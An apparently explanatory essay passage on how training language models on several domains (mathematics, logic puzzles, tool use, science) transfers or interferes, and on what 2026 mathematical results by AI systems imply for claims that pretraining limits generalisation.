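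Data from other domains can still help tool use when the domains are combined in training. The copy trained on all five domains scored 60.7 on BFCL, slightly above the tool-use specialist's 59.1. It beat the relevant specialist on six of nine tests and never trailed by more than 2.3 points.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split without the large instruction-tuning stage. They trained the same base model on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. Its score on MATH500 rose by 18 to 26 points whichever domain it trained on. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, its score rose by 77 points after training on such puzzles but by only 4 to 13 after training on the other domains. They suggest that pretraining contained plenty of mathematics but few of these puzzles.

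The science results look like moderate transfer, but most of the gain may come from learning the answer format. The model started near 10 per cent on GPQA, where guessing would score 25. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6 and training on logic raised it to 21.5, both still below chance. Only training on puzzles raised it slightly above chance, to 29.2.

The order of training also affected scores. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83 per cent on mathematics and 41 on science, while the reverse order gave about 78 and 25. Knowing which tasks a model trained on is therefore not enough to predict its scores.

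Researchers disagree about how much domains interfere when trained together. The *To Mix or To Merge* results show little interference, but *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that a model trained jointly on four domains performed well below what separate training achieved in each. *CARE-RL* (2026) proposes a method for reducing conflicts between mathematics, chat and instruction following. Differences in earlier tuning and choice of domains could explain the disagreement.

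Most of these studies, including *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), use Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. In supervised tuning, at least, the pattern persists in larger models. Siboni and Rostami repeated their measurements on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and training on critiques hurt performance on multi-hop questions at every size. The training mixtures they chose using the largest model also beat equal shares of all question types in 11 of 12 tests on the smaller models.

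### What the mathematics of 2026 implies

AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had helped to solve such problems before its release. The model also scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

These results rule out treating Llama 2's scores as a general limit. Three of the tasks on which Llama-2 13B did little or no better than guessing are among the 23 in BIG-Bench Hard, on which the first Olmo 3 Think 32B averages 89.8. If Olmo 3 scored at chance on all three, it would need to average about 99 on the other twenty. It does better partly because it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

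A weaker version of the argument that pretraining sets the limit still holds. Newer models also have different pretraining, and RLVR can only reinforce answers that a model sometimes produces. But a proof that mathematicians had long failed to find wasn't in the pretraining data. If finding such a proof counts as "extrapolating from pretraining data", then being able only to extrapolate isn't much of a limit.

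Mathematics is one of the domains that developers train on most, so an open problem is an extremely hard new example of a familiar kind of task. The proofs therefore don't settle whether models generalise beyond the task clusters they were trained on. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, is closer to a test of new tasks, and OpenAI also reports a score of 99.9 per cent on it. But without access to the training mixture, outsiders can't tell whether the model had practised on similar games.

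A proof can also be checked, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Olmo 3 is a small example. When its developers tripled the length of reinforcement learning, its IFBench score rose by 20 points, but its AlpacaEval score fell by 5.

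If they are right, whether a program can check a task's answer may now matter more than which cluster the task belongs to. The transfer experiments can't confirm this, because nearly all their tests have answers that can be checked automatically. Even the tasks that Huan and colleagues class as "non-reasoning" are scored by accuracy, so the broad gains from mathematics training may not extend to work such as writing a good report.
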